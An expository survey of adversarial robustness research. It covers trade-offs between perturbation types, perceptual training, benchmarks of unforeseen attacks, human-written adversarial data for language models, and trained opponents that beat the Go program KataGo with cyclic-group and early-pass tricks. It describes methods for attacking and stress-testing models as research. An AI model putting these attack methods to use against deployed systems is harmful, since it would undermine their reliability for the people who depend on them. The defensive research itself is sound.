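Training on $L_1$ noise gives a lot of protection against $L_\infty$ noise, but training on $L_\infty$ noise gives much less protection against $L_1$ noise. Training on noise gives almost no protection against rotations, and vice versa. Engstrom and colleagues had earlier found cases where training against $L_\infty$ noise made a network less robust to rotations and shifts.

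### A task where two kinds of robustness conflict

Tramèr and Boneh prove that such conflicts can be unavoidable, using a simple task with two classes, $+1$ and $-1$. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the correct label, say, 95% of the time. It also has $d$ weak features, which are mostly random noise but on average lean slightly towards the label. With $d=10{,}000$ and an average lean of 0.02, their sum averages 200 in the positive class and $-200$ in the negative class, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right about 98% of the time.

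A classifier that uses only the strong feature withstands $L_\infty$ noise of 0.04, which is far too small to turn $+1$ into $-1$. But an $L_1$ attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature by changing it alone. A classifier that uses the sum of the weak features withstands the $L_1$ attacker, who can change the sum by only 2, but not the $L_\infty$ attacker, who can shift every weak feature by 0.04 and move the sum from 200 to $-200$.

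No classifier can avoid this. Suppose the $L_\infty$ attacker takes a positive input and lowers all its weak features by 0.04, while the $L_1$ attacker takes a negative input and reverses its strong feature. Both altered inputs have a strong feature that is usually positive and weak features that are negative on average. Their distributions are identical, so any classifier's error rates on the two must add up to at least 100%. The same holds with the classes swapped, so the average robust error over both attacks is at least 50%, which is no better than guessing. Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs mutually exclusive perturbations.

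They prove nearly the same result for $L_\infty$ noise and rotations. If the features form a grid, like pixels, a small rotation or shift can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. A classifier that ignores every position where the strong feature might end up relies on weak features that noise can reverse. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 49 possible positions, and the guaranteed error approaches 50% as the number of positions grows.

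Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that the proof does not make a conflict inevitable for photographs, which are far more complicated than this task. Their CIFAR-10 results suggest that some of the conflict is avoidable. Rotating a CIFAR-10 picture leaves black areas at its edges, so a program could send pictures with black edges to the network trained on rotations and all others to the network trained on noise. This would average about 77% accuracy over the two attacks. A single network trained on both averaged 73%, so its training missed a better solution.

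### Training on several attacks at once

The obvious remedy is to train against every expected attack. Tramèr and Boneh's "max" strategy runs each attack on each image and trains on the result with the highest loss. The "avg" strategy trains on all the results. With either strategy, the computation needed to generate attacks grows in proportion to the number of attack types.

One network trained in this way does better against the whole set of attacks than any network trained on a single attack, but it does worse against each attack than the network trained only on that one. On MNIST, networks trained separately reached 91.4% against $L_\infty$ noise and 94.6% against rotations and shifts. A network trained on both with the max strategy reached 83.8% when the attacker could choose the worse of the two for each image. Without any trade-off, it could have reached 91.4%. On CIFAR-10, the shortfall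 was about five percentage points, both when the attacks were noise and rotations and when they were the two kinds of noise.

An attacker can also combine attacks, for example by using half the permitted rotation and half the permitted noise. This reduced the MNIST network's accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%, although it had trained on both attacks. On CIFAR-10, mixing noise with rotations reduced accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%, but mixing the two kinds of noise reduced it only from 61.1% to 58.0%. We would expect mixing noise to have a small effect if a network is close to linear near each image. Half of one perturbation then does half its damage, so a mixture can't do more damage than the worse of the two. Rotations do not combine with noise in this simple way.

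A network may also only seem robust to a second attack. MNIST networks trained on $L_\infty$ noise of up to 0.3 learn to ignore pixel values below about that level. An $L_1$ or $L_2$ attacker can raise a single black pixel well above 0.3, but the gradient at a black pixel is zero, so attacks that follow gradients fail, a problem known as gradient masking. The network seems robust to $L_1$ and $L_2$ noise until an attack that doesn't need gradients breaks it. The same thing happened when Tramèr and Boneh trained one MNIST network on $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ noise together, and its true accuracy against all three was only about 50%.

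### A bound for attacks that nobody foresaw

Developers often cannot list the attacks in advance. *Science of Safe AI* describes robustness to threats unseen in training as a pressing need. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) ask when training on a source perturbation set $S$ will also protect against a larger target set $T$ that contains $S$.

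They divide the network into a feature extractor $h$, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final classifier $g$. The variation of $h$ over a perturbation set $U$ is the expected largest distance between the features of two perturbed versions of the same input:

$$V(h,U)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in U(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2\Big].$$

Let $R_U$ now stand for the average worst-case loss over $U$ instead of the proportion of errors. Suppose that $g$'s output changes by at most $\sigma$ times the change in features, and that the loss changes by at most $\rho$ times the change in output. Then

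$$R_T(f)-R_S(f)\le \rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T).$$

To see why, take the worst perturbation of $x$ in $T(x)$ and any perturbation in $S(x)$. Both lie in $T(x)$, so their features differ by at most $V(h,T)$ on average, and their losses by at most $\rho\sigma V(h,T)$ on average. The worst perturbation in $S(x)$ has at least as high a loss as the one we picked, so the same bound holds for the gap between the two worst-case losses.

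The learner doesn't know $T$, so it can't measure $V(h,T)$. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that an expansion function $s$ exists such that $V(h,T)\le s(V(h,S))$ for every feature extractor $h$ the learner might use. The function must increase with its input and approach zero as its input does. If such a function exists, the learner can lower the bound by reducing the variation over $S$, which it can measure, without knowing anything else about $T$.

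An expansion function may not exist. Suppose $S$ allows only changes in brightness and $T$ also allows rotations. Features that don't change with brightness but do change with rotation have zero variation over $S$ and positive variation over $T$, so no expansion function can cover them. The same is true if $S$ contains only the original image, so the theorem doesn't apply to ordinary training.

For linear feature extractors, Dai and colleagues prove that a linear expansion function exists between norm balls if the features don't amplify some directions vastly more than others. But its slope can be steep. In Tramèr and Boneh's task, the strong feature varies by at most 0.08 under $L_\infty$ noise of 0.04 but by 4 under the $L_1$ attack, so the slope must be at least 50.

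Dai and colleagues also measured variation in 315 saved versions of 15 CIFAR-10 networks. When the source was $L_\infty$ noise of 8/255, adding $L_2$ noise of 0.5 to the target did not increase the variation (a slope of 1.00). Swapping the two kinds of noise gave a slope of 16.12. Transfer from $L_\infty$ to $L_2$ noise is therefore much more promising than the reverse. These slopes describe only the networks in the sample, and Dai and colleagues concede that neural networks in general may have no expansion function. They also say the bound can be too loose to predict losses well.

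### Reducing variation during training

The theorem suggests adding a penalty to adversarial training:

$$\max_{z\in S(x)}L(f(z),y)+\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x)}\|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2.$$

For each image, projected gradient descent searches for two perturbed versions whose features are as far apart as possible, and the training step brings those features closer together. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the main experiments, $h$ was the whole network.

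Dai and colleagues tested the trained CIFAR-10 networks on larger noise budgets, recolouring, and an attack called StAdv, which shifts pixels by small distances that vary across the image. A network trained on $L_2$ noise alone classified 66.7% of the images correctly under the training attack. When the attacker could also use StAdv, accuracy fell to 0.8%, so the protection had not transferred. Adding the penalty raised this to 34.4% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 88.5% to 85.2%.

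For networks trained on $L_\infty$ noise, the penalty reduced clean accuracy more. In one, accuracy against the training attack and StAdv together rose from 4.4% to 18.6%, but clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 72.9%. This drop is unsurprising, since a network can eliminate variation by ignoring its input. When the attacker could use every attack in the test, none of the CIFAR-10 networks exceeded 15% accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the penalty raised accuracy under the same condition by only one to three percentage points.

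By contrast, allowing recolouring in addition to the training attack barely reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10, even without the penalty. Noise training may also protect against recolouring, or the recolouring attack may be weaker. Including a normally trained network in the comparison would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

### Replacing the norm with a perceptual distance

Another approach is to choose a source set broad enough to cover most attacks. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, measure the size of a change with LPIPS, a learned distance that compares the activations two images produce inside a neural network. They argue that the set of images within a small LPIPS distance of an original closely matches the set that people can't tell apart from it. In perceptual adversarial training, the attacker may change pixels in any way that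 keeps this distance within a fixed limit.

The table combines their results for a budget of 1 with tests by Dai and colleagues, who also added the variation penalty. It gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images classified correctly. Under "Worst of four", the attacker chooses among $L_\infty$ noise, $L_2$ noise, StAdv and recolouring. The last column gives accuracy under a strong perceptual attack with a budget of 0.5.

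| Perceptual training | Clean | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | StAdv | Worst of four | Perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget 0.5 | 86.6 | 38.8 | 5.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Budget 0.5, with penalty | 85.1 | 31.4 | 44.9 | 24.9 | 29.7 |
| Budget 1 | 71.6 | 28.7 | 64.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |
| Budget 1, with penalty | 72.5 | 29.4 | 61.8 | 28.8 | 30.8 |

With a budget of 1, the network withstands StAdv on most images without having trained on it. But it is less accurate than the smaller-budget network on clean images and against $L_\infty$ noise. The penalty gives the smaller-budget network most of the same overall protection and lowers its clean accuracy by only 1.5 points, though it also makes it somewhat less robust to noise.

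Dai and colleagues point out that perceptual attacks include a large part of the other attacks in the test, so the good result against StAdv is partly protection within one very broad family. That is still useful, because the developer doesn't have to anticipate StAdv. A more serious weakness is that without the penalty, the network trained with a budget of 1 scores only 9.8% against a perceptual attack with half that budget. The training attack was probably too weak to find many of the images that a stronger search finds.

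### Benchmarks of unforeseen attacks

A defence that works against several attacks may fail against a new one. To test for this, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a test for ImageNet networks from attacks not used in training, including adversarially chosen fog, snow and JPEG compression. Existing defences gave little protection against these attacks.

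In a larger test on CIFAR-10, *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) evaluated 16 defended networks against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks in all. The attacks included noise, recolouring, StAdv, perceptual attacks, two kinds of JPEG attack and elastic attacks, which warp the picture smoothly. No network had trained on all nine kinds. Because some attacks are harder than others, the benchmark divides a network's accuracy against each attack by that of a standard network trained on that exact attack, and multiplies by 100.

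The best average score was 67.76, but the best score for a network on its own worst attack was 3.30, from perceptual training with the variation penalty. Perceptual training alone came second with 3.04. Even if the specialist network had been perfect, a score of 3.30 would mean 3.3% accuracy, below the 10% expected from guessing among the ten classes. The much higher results of both methods on four attacks therefore depended heavily on which four were tested.

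Extra training data also raised the average. The top network had trained on three kinds of noise and extra data. Without the extra data, the same method scored 63.54. A network trained only on $L_2$ noise, but with a million synthetic images, scored higher, at 65.44. In a separate experiment with perceptual training, *MultiRobustBench* also found that a million synthetic images improved average robustness but made little difference to the worst case.

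Attacks that move pixels were generally the hardest to resist. The best scores were 38.48 against elastic attacks and 50.35 against StAdv. A network trained on $L_\infty$ noise had the best elastic score, which suggests that noise training can transfer to some spatial attacks, though not very well. Longer perceptual training improved robustness to most attacks and raised the average score, but it reduced robustness to elastic attacks, which lowered the worst-case score.

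### Attacks limited by trace and group norms

Any grid of pixel changes is a sum of simple patterns, each formed by multiplying a column of numbers by a row of numbers. The trace norm adds up the strengths of these patterns. The blur-like attack of Kazemi and colleagues limits this total. At each step, it adds the pattern that best aligns with the gradient.

A group norm divides the image into regions and applies the trace norm in each, so at each step the attack changes only the region where a pattern is most effective. On MNIST, this reduced the average number of changed pixels from 466 to 55 out of 784, with almost no loss of effectiveness.

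Networks trained against adversarial noise are often vulnerable to structured attacks. In *Minimally Distorted Structured Adversarial Attacks*, Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang (2022) tested a CIFAR-10 network that had been trained with a strengthened form of $L_\infty$ adversarial training. A trace-norm attack reduced its accuracy to 1.7%, while $L_\infty$ noise of 16/255 reduced it to 16.3%. The two sets of attacked images were about equally close to the originals on an automatic measure of visual similarity, although the trace-norm changes were larger in $L_2$ distance.

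An earlier version of this work, *Generating Structured Adversarial Attacks Using Frank-Wolfe Method* (2021), suggested that structured attacks could serve as regularizers that make models more robust or help them generalize to datasets with a different structure. The 2022 paper tests the effect on robustness by using trace-norm attacks for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the network trained this way classified 28.2% of images correctly under a trace-norm attack, compared with 19.1% for a network trained on $L_\infty$ noise and 11.5% for one trained on $L_2$ noise. A good deal of the protection transferred to $L_\infty$ noise of 4/255, where it classified 50.1% correctly, compared with 65.1% for the network trained on $L_\infty$ noise.

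The MNIST results are harder to interpret. With both architectures, networks trained on $L_\infty$ noise did better against the stronger trace-norm attack than networks trained on trace-norm attacks (86.0% versus at most 77.5% in the smaller architecture). Gradient masking may explain this, since the trace-norm attack also uses gradients and training MNIST networks on $L_\infty$ noise is known to mask them. An attack that doesn't use gradients would show whether it does. Kazemi and colleagues did not report training on group-norm attacks, and they did not test the suggestion about structurally different datasets.

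### Learning how weather changes a picture

When the threat is natural variation, a developer can learn a model of it from data. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020) uses a model $G(x,\delta)$ that changes conditions such as the weather in a picture $x$, according to the setting $\delta$. The model may be a known formula or a network trained on examples. Adversarial training then searches for the settings that are hardest for the classifier, instead of the hardest pixel noise.

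A model of snow can be useful on images outside its training set, and Robey also applies models learned on one dataset to others. Transfer between datasets is easier to expect than transfer between kinds of change. Training a classifier on snow doesn't guarantee robustness to glare, and someone still has to decide which conditions to model.

### Text models and recent attempts at broader protection

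Protection can be just as uneven for text. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) covers models that rank search results and reward models, which grade a language model's answers. Training on word swaps consistently improved robustness to them, but neither this nor training on small numerical perturbations reliably helped against inserted text. In some cases, stronger training was associated with less robustness to inserted sentences. For reward models, training on inserted text protected well against swaps and perturbations, and did so better than training with projected gradient descent. Robustness could improve without making the models less useful on ordinary inputs.

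Much of the recent work on image classifiers still aims to make them robust to several attacks with an acceptable amount of computation. According to *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025), networks trained from scratch on many attacks often fail to become robust to all of them, so developers commonly fine-tune an existing network instead. One method picks an attack at random for each step, and another favors the attacks that the network currently resists least. With many attacks, the second method takes a lot of computation because it has to keep measuring robustness to each one.

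*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes the gains from mixed training, new training objectives, larger models and ensembles as limited. This assessment may be biased because the paper proposes an alternative, but the benchmark results support it. The paper also cites evidence that larger models are more robust across attack budgets. In the 2023 benchmark, however, smaller networks generally scored better across different kinds of attack after perceptual training. A larger model may therefore help against a stronger version of a familiar attack without helping against an unfamiliar one.

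## Do examples written by people to fool a model make better training data?

A person can write an entirely new input and give the correct answer for it, which few attack programs can do. In adversarial data collection, a writer sees a model's answers and tries to write an input that the model gets wrong. Other people check the label, and the developers retrain the model on the collected examples. The writer acts as a counterexample oracle, so the procedure is a fairly direct test of learning from counterexamples.

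The best-known experiments date from 2019 to 2021 and used BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, language models that researchers fine-tuned for one task at a time. Current language models are far more capable, so the scores are outdated, but the comparisons between kinds of training data are still informative.

### Adversarial NLI

In natural language inference (NLI), a model decides whether a passage makes a sentence, called the hypothesis, definitely true, definitely false or neither. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave each writer a passage and one of these three labels. The writer had to produce a hypothesis that fit the label but that the model would misclassify, and saw the model's probabilities after each attempt. An error counted only if at least two other people confirmed the label.

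After each of the first two rounds, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model for the writers to attack. The first round used BERT, and the next two used groups of RoBERTa models. Confirmed model errors fell from 18.3% of examples in the first round to 8.1% in the second. The third round added news, fiction and other kinds of text, and its error rate was 8.6% overall but 6.9% on Wikipedia passages. The models had become harder to fool, though the switch from BERT to RoBERTa presumably explains part of the first drop.

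The label checks removed 38% of the model's apparent errors as unconfirmed in the first round, and about half in the later rounds. We expect this share to rise as models improve, for the same reason as with generated images.

Nie and colleagues then replaced part of an ordinary training set with the same number of adversarial examples. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 45.1% to 72.6% on first-round examples and from 27.1% to 42.0% on third-round ones. On two ordinary NLI collections, SNLI and MNLI, accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point. Nie and colleagues conclude that adversarial data are more efficient than ordinary data, but accuracy clearly improved only on adversarial tests.

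Some of those gains may have little to do with reading the passages. A model trained on all the data but shown only the hypotheses scored 46.3% on the second-round test, compared with 48.9% for the full model. Without the adversarial data, the hypothesis-only model had scored 29.4%, so it must have learned to guess some answers from the writers' wording. Nie and colleagues attribute the narrow gap between the hypothesis-only and full models to the difficulty of the test. They point out that RoBERTa reached about 86% on MNLI after training on the adversarial data alone. A hypothesis-only model trained on the same data scored little more than 50% on MNLI, so models do learn some real inference from the data.

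### A randomized comparison

Writers who choose to attack a model may differ from those who write ordinary examples. To avoid this problem, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, 2021) assigned writers at random to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without seeing a model. All three groups used the same 10,000 short Wikipedia passages. Writers wrote five questions for each passage they saw and marked the answers in the text. Base pay was the same, but writers facing a model could double it by fooling the model with all five questions.

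The table shows how often RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer after training on 11,300 questions of each kind. The middle column uses a random sample of all the questions written to fool BERT, including those that failed to.

| Test questions | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on attempts to fool BERT | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
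| DROP, also written to fool a model | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| SQuAD | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| NewsQA | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| TriviaQA | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |

Training on adversarial questions helped the model answer other adversarial questions, but training on ordinary questions usually worked better for everything else. When trained on ordinary questions instead of adversarial ones, BERT scored significantly higher on nine of twelve independent test sets, by more than ten percentage points on six of them.

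Adding questions that had fooled BERT hurt RoBERTa's performance on SQuAD even when the training data also included ordinary questions. RoBERTa scored 61.9% after training on an existing set of 23,100 ordinary questions. Adding more ordinary questions raised this to 66.6%, while adding the ones that had fooled BERT lowered it to 58.2%.

Questions that seemed to fool BERT were also usually less useful than a random sample of attempts. Nie and colleagues had found that confirmed model errors were much more useful than unconfirmed examples, but the unconfirmed examples could also have wrong labels, which may explain part of the difference. Kaushik and colleagues checked only about a fifth of the questions and discarded all of a writer's work if too many were bad. Wrong answers missed by this check would be more common among the questions that seemed to fool BERT, which may be one reason those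 questions did worse.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when collection continues for much longer. The researchers used only ten passages so that a model could improve quickly, and collected NLI examples over 20 rounds from three separate groups of writers. One group saw no model, one tried to fool a fixed RoBERTa, and one tried to fool a RoBERTa that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses, of which roughly 7,000 passed the label checks.

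The main test was about 1,000 hypotheses that NLI researchers wrote about the same ten passages without interacting with a model. Ordinary data gave the best accuracy for the first four rounds, but adding more soon stopped helping. After 20 rounds, the model trained on examples from the third group was right 84.4% of the time, compared with 93.2% for people. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the latter was right about 79% of the time. The model trained on data from attacks on the fixed model scored between those two models.

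The amount of data does not explain the result, since the ordinary set was about 11% larger than the best-performing one. Each adversarial example cost roughly twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues consider them better value because adding ordinary ones had stopped improving the model.

The winning set was also more varied. It contained 25,600 different pairs of adjacent words, compared with 23,300 in an equally large sample of ordinary data, and its hypotheses were less alike. Examples written against the fixed model were slightly more alike than ordinary ones, as we would expect if writers repeat a trick for as long as it works.

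### How both results can hold

Kaushik and colleagues ran a single round against fixed models and found that ordinary data did better. Ordinary data also did better in each of the first four rounds of the longer experiment, so stopping it after one round would have led to the same conclusion.

The two experiments also differed greatly in how thoroughly the training data covered the test passages. Wallace and colleagues collected about 700 examples per passage and tested on the same passages. Writers may well prefer certain tricks, but after 20 rounds with an improving model, they had probably tried most of the ways a model can fail on ten passages. The training sets that Kaushik and colleagues built around BERT had about three questions per passage, and most of their tests used other sources. When Wallace and colleagues tested their final models on NLI examples from elsewhere, models trained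 on the three kinds of data did about equally well, so the advantage of adversarial data was confined to the passages in the training set.

Adversarial data did not hurt performance on those outside tests, although it had in question answering. A likely reason is that Wallace and colleagues started with a RoBERTa model already trained on several large collections of ordinary NLI examples.

It also matters which model the writers were fooling, but not consistently. Training on questions that had fooled BERT gave RoBERTa nine extra points on questions written to fool RoBERTa, but gave BERT only two. ELECTRA gained nothing on such tests from questions written to fool ELECTRA. But in the 20-round experiment, the data helped the attacked model most. That model made 26% fewer errors with the winning set than with ordinary data, while a newer model, ALBERT, made about 16% fewer.

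Test scores can be misleading for the same reason. On the second-round test of Adversarial NLI, the RoBERTa model that the writers had tried to fool scored 19.3%, while BERT, generally the weaker model, scored 32.6%, about the same as guessing.

The tasks differed too, so these explanations are partly guesswork. Running 20 rounds over thousands of passages, with tests on both familiar and unfamiliar text, would show how much the results depend on the number of rounds and how much on coverage.

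### If writers sampled errors at random

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyses an idealised version in which writers return random counterexamples. In each round, the developers train a model whose error on the current data is at most $\varepsilon$. The next training set is an equal mixture of the original data and the errors of every model so far.

Suppose the original data come from $D$, and each model is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the distribution it is trained on. The first model is trained on $D$. The second is trained on an equal mix of $D$ and the first model's errors, so it is wrong on at most $2\varepsilon$ of each half, and the two models share mistakes on at most $2\varepsilon^2$ of inputs from $D$. The third is trained on equal parts of $D$, the first model's errors and the second model's errors, so it is wrong on at most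 $3\varepsilon$ of each part. It therefore shares mistakes with the first model on at most $3\varepsilon^2$ of inputs from $D$ and with the second on at most $6\varepsilon^2$. A majority vote of the three is wrong only where at least two of them are, so its error is at most $11\varepsilon^2$. With $\varepsilon=1\%$, this is about 0.1%.

Further rounds do not always help. Shirali and colleagues prove that in some cases the vote's error stays at or above $\varepsilon^2/8$ no matter how many rounds are run, because each batch of errors becomes a smaller part of the mixture as others are added. After 20 batches, each is only 1/21 of the data, so a model with a 5% error rate could get an entire early batch wrong. Głuch and Urbanke's algorithm avoids this limit by submitting its combined vote and altered versions of it, whereas the writers here see only the latest model.

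This is compatible with the gains that Wallace and colleagues found after the third round. The lower bound describes a worst case, and the three-round guarantee is uninformative at their error rates, because $11\varepsilon^2$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$ only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 9%. In simulations on SNLI and CIFAR-10, which replaced the writers with a program that gave more weight to misclassified examples, the vote's error did level off above zero, even though a perfect classifier existed.

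Wrong labels make things worse even with random sampling. Shirali and colleagues prove that if the share of inputs with random labels exceeds $\varepsilon$, these inputs come to make up a substantial part of the training data.

### Favourite tricks and natural errors

Real writers have reasons not to sample at random. Most earn a bonus for each success, and they can see which attempts work. *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (2022), a report by one team of writers, recommends practice runs before collection starts so that writers can learn a model's weaknesses. Writers' choices are also not symmetric in the sense of Braverman and colleagues, because a trick that exploits the model's tendencies may not work if the model and the target are swapped.

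The tricks writers use change as models improve. Of the errors that Nie and colleagues classified, 38% involved numbers and dates in the first round and 32% in the second, but only 10% or 17% did in the third (the paper gives both figures). *Dynabench* (2021), which describes a platform for collecting such examples, warns of cyclical progress, in which writers concentrate on one weakness while the model forgets what it learned in earlier rounds.

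A change in the mix of questions does not by itself show that the data differ from natural errors. In test sets of 1,130 questions each, Kaushik and colleagues counted 148 ordinary questions beginning with "when", 103 among questions written to fool BERT, and 50 among those that fooled it. The drop from 148 to 103 shows that writers changed what they asked. But the drop from 103 to 50 could just mean that BERT answers "when" questions well, in which case a random counterexample oracle would also return few of them.

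A better comparison would be between the ordinary questions that BERT got wrong and the questions that writers used to fool it. The data that Kaushik and colleagues published includes both kinds, written about the same passages. BERT gave exactly the right answer to only about a third of the ordinary test questions, so there should be plenty of errors to compare.

Researchers could first compare how often each type of reasoning appears in the two sets. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) provides a detailed scheme for classifying types of reasoning in NLI. Researchers could then train a classifier to tell the two sets apart and test it on passages and writers that were not in its training data. If the test contains equal numbers of questions from each set, 50% accuracy would mean that the classifier found no difference. An accuracy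 of 80% would mean that some kind of question is at least 60 percentage points more common in one set than in the other.

Training one model on each set, and a third on random ordinary questions, would then show whether the difference matters. If natural errors helped and the writers' questions did not, the problem would be how people choose counterexamples. If neither helped, random counterexamples would be less useful for these models than the theory suggests.

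### Counterexamples written by models

Finding errors by hand takes longer as models improve. In Adversarial NLI, each confirmed error took a little over three minutes on average in the first round and almost six in the second. It would presumably take longer still with current language models, which is one reason to use models to help find errors.

In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), a generator learned from both ordinary questions and questions that people had written to fool earlier models. It then produced a much larger set of questions, and other models filtered or corrected the answers. People fooled a model trained on the combined data in 8.8% of cases, compared with 17.6% for a model trained without the generated questions. The model trained on the combined data also did better on nine of the twelve test collections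 that Kaushik and colleagues had used.

The generator imitated old counterexamples rather than searching for errors in the model under training, so much of the benefit may come from the number and variety of questions. The same work shows a familiar trade-off in a comparison of equal-sized training sets from two generators, one that learned from adversarial questions and one that learned from ordinary questions. On questions that had fooled RoBERTa, the model trained on the a­dversarial generator's data scored 33.3 for word overlap with the correct answer, compared with 22.3 for the model trained on the other set. On SQuAD, it scored 80.1, compared with 82.6.

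Models can also make suggestions and leave the final wording to people. In *Models in the Loop* (2021), some kinds of help slowed adversarial writers slightly, but the best kinds led to data that improved accuracy on the hardest questions. *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024) describes four rounds of collecting German hate-speech examples, in which writers received candidates to check or adapt. Training on the roughly 11,000 examples raised scores by 18 to 20 percentage points on the project's own adversarial test and on HateCheck, a separate suite of test cases, though neither test measures accuracy on posts as they normally appear.

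A more recent NLI experiment, *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025), used a language model to write contrast sets, which contain small edits that change the correct answer, whether or not they fool the model. Averaged over six kinds of edit, training on them reduced the error rate from 16.8% to 9.4% on the original contrast set, but only from 15.0% to 12.1% on a new one. Much of the first gain was probably specific to that set. On the ordinary test set, accuracy for entailed and neutral hypotheses changed by only 0.2 percentage points, up for one and down for the other.

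People can still check what models write, but stricter checking does not always produce better training data. In *EVADE* (2025), removing NLI labels that human checkers had rejected did not bring a fine-tuned model closer to the spread of human judgements. Coverage is also a problem, and *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) argues that the small adversarial datasets used in safety training for chat models leave out too much of natural language.

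## Does repeated attack and retraining produce a robust system?

People write adversarial examples slowly, and other people have to check the labels. A board game avoids both problems, because a program can attack the defender in millions of games and the final score shows who won. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that Go should be especially favourable for robustness, because the best programs play far better than any human, an attacker can choose only among legal moves, and strong play and robust play need not conflict. If repeated attack and retraining doesn't work in Go, it probably won't work easily elsewhere.

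### How trained opponents beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a strong open-source program, learned the game by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. The number of search steps, called visits, measures how much KataGo computes before each move.

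Self-play resembles adversarial training because the program always faces an opponent that is trying to win. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) showed that KataGo was far from such a strategy.

They trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It could query KataGo's network about any position, so its search could predict KataGo's replies, but it could not see the network's parameters. Because the adversary started from random parameters and would have lost every game against the full program, it first played an early version of KataGo. As its win rate rose, it faced later versions and then versions that used more search.

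The first opponent beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search. Training it took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead under the scoring rules.

Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a fixed rule about when KataGo may pass, then trained a new opponent. This opponent got KataGo to build a ring-shaped group around some of the opponent's stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo usually misjudged the ring as safe. The "cyclic" opponent beat the patched program in 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Even at 10 million visits, it beat the unpatched program in 72% of games.

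Neither opponent plays Go well, and human amateurs beat both. An amateur facing the cyclic opponent can capture the stones inside the ring before the ring is in danger. KataGo's mistakes are therefore clear counterexamples, since even a weak player knows the right answer.

### Three defences

Tseng and colleagues tested three ways of making a Go program robust. KataGo's developers had already begun the first in December 2022, by starting 0.08% of self-play games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions with cyclic groups on the board. The resulting networks defended well against the original cyclic opponent.

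The second defence alternated between attack and retraining for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest opponent and the rest against itself. When the defender's win rate stopped rising, Tseng and colleagues trained the opponent against this improved version.

The third defence changed the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer, so it might have trouble recognising a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

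The table shows how often each opponent won. The last column gives the computing power used to train the opponent as a percentage of that used to train the defender. Both totals include the training of all earlier versions on which each was built.

| Defender | Opponent | Defender's visits | Opponent's wins (%) | Relative compute (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97 | 10 |
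| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained, new trick | 512 | 91 | 6 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65 | 13 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 75 | 9 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56 | 9 |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round opponent | 65,536 | 42 | 26 |
| After nine rounds | New cyclic | 512 | 81 | 5 |
| After nine rounds | New cyclic | 4,096 | 4 | 5 |
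| Transformer | Original cyclic | 512 | 2.5 | 393 |
| Transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78 | 467 |

All three defences failed against retrained opponents, and most of the successful attacks were still cyclic. The exception was an opponent that got KataGo to give away two stones. Taking one stone back would have repeated an earlier position, which the rules forbid. KataGo made this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks such moves as illegal.

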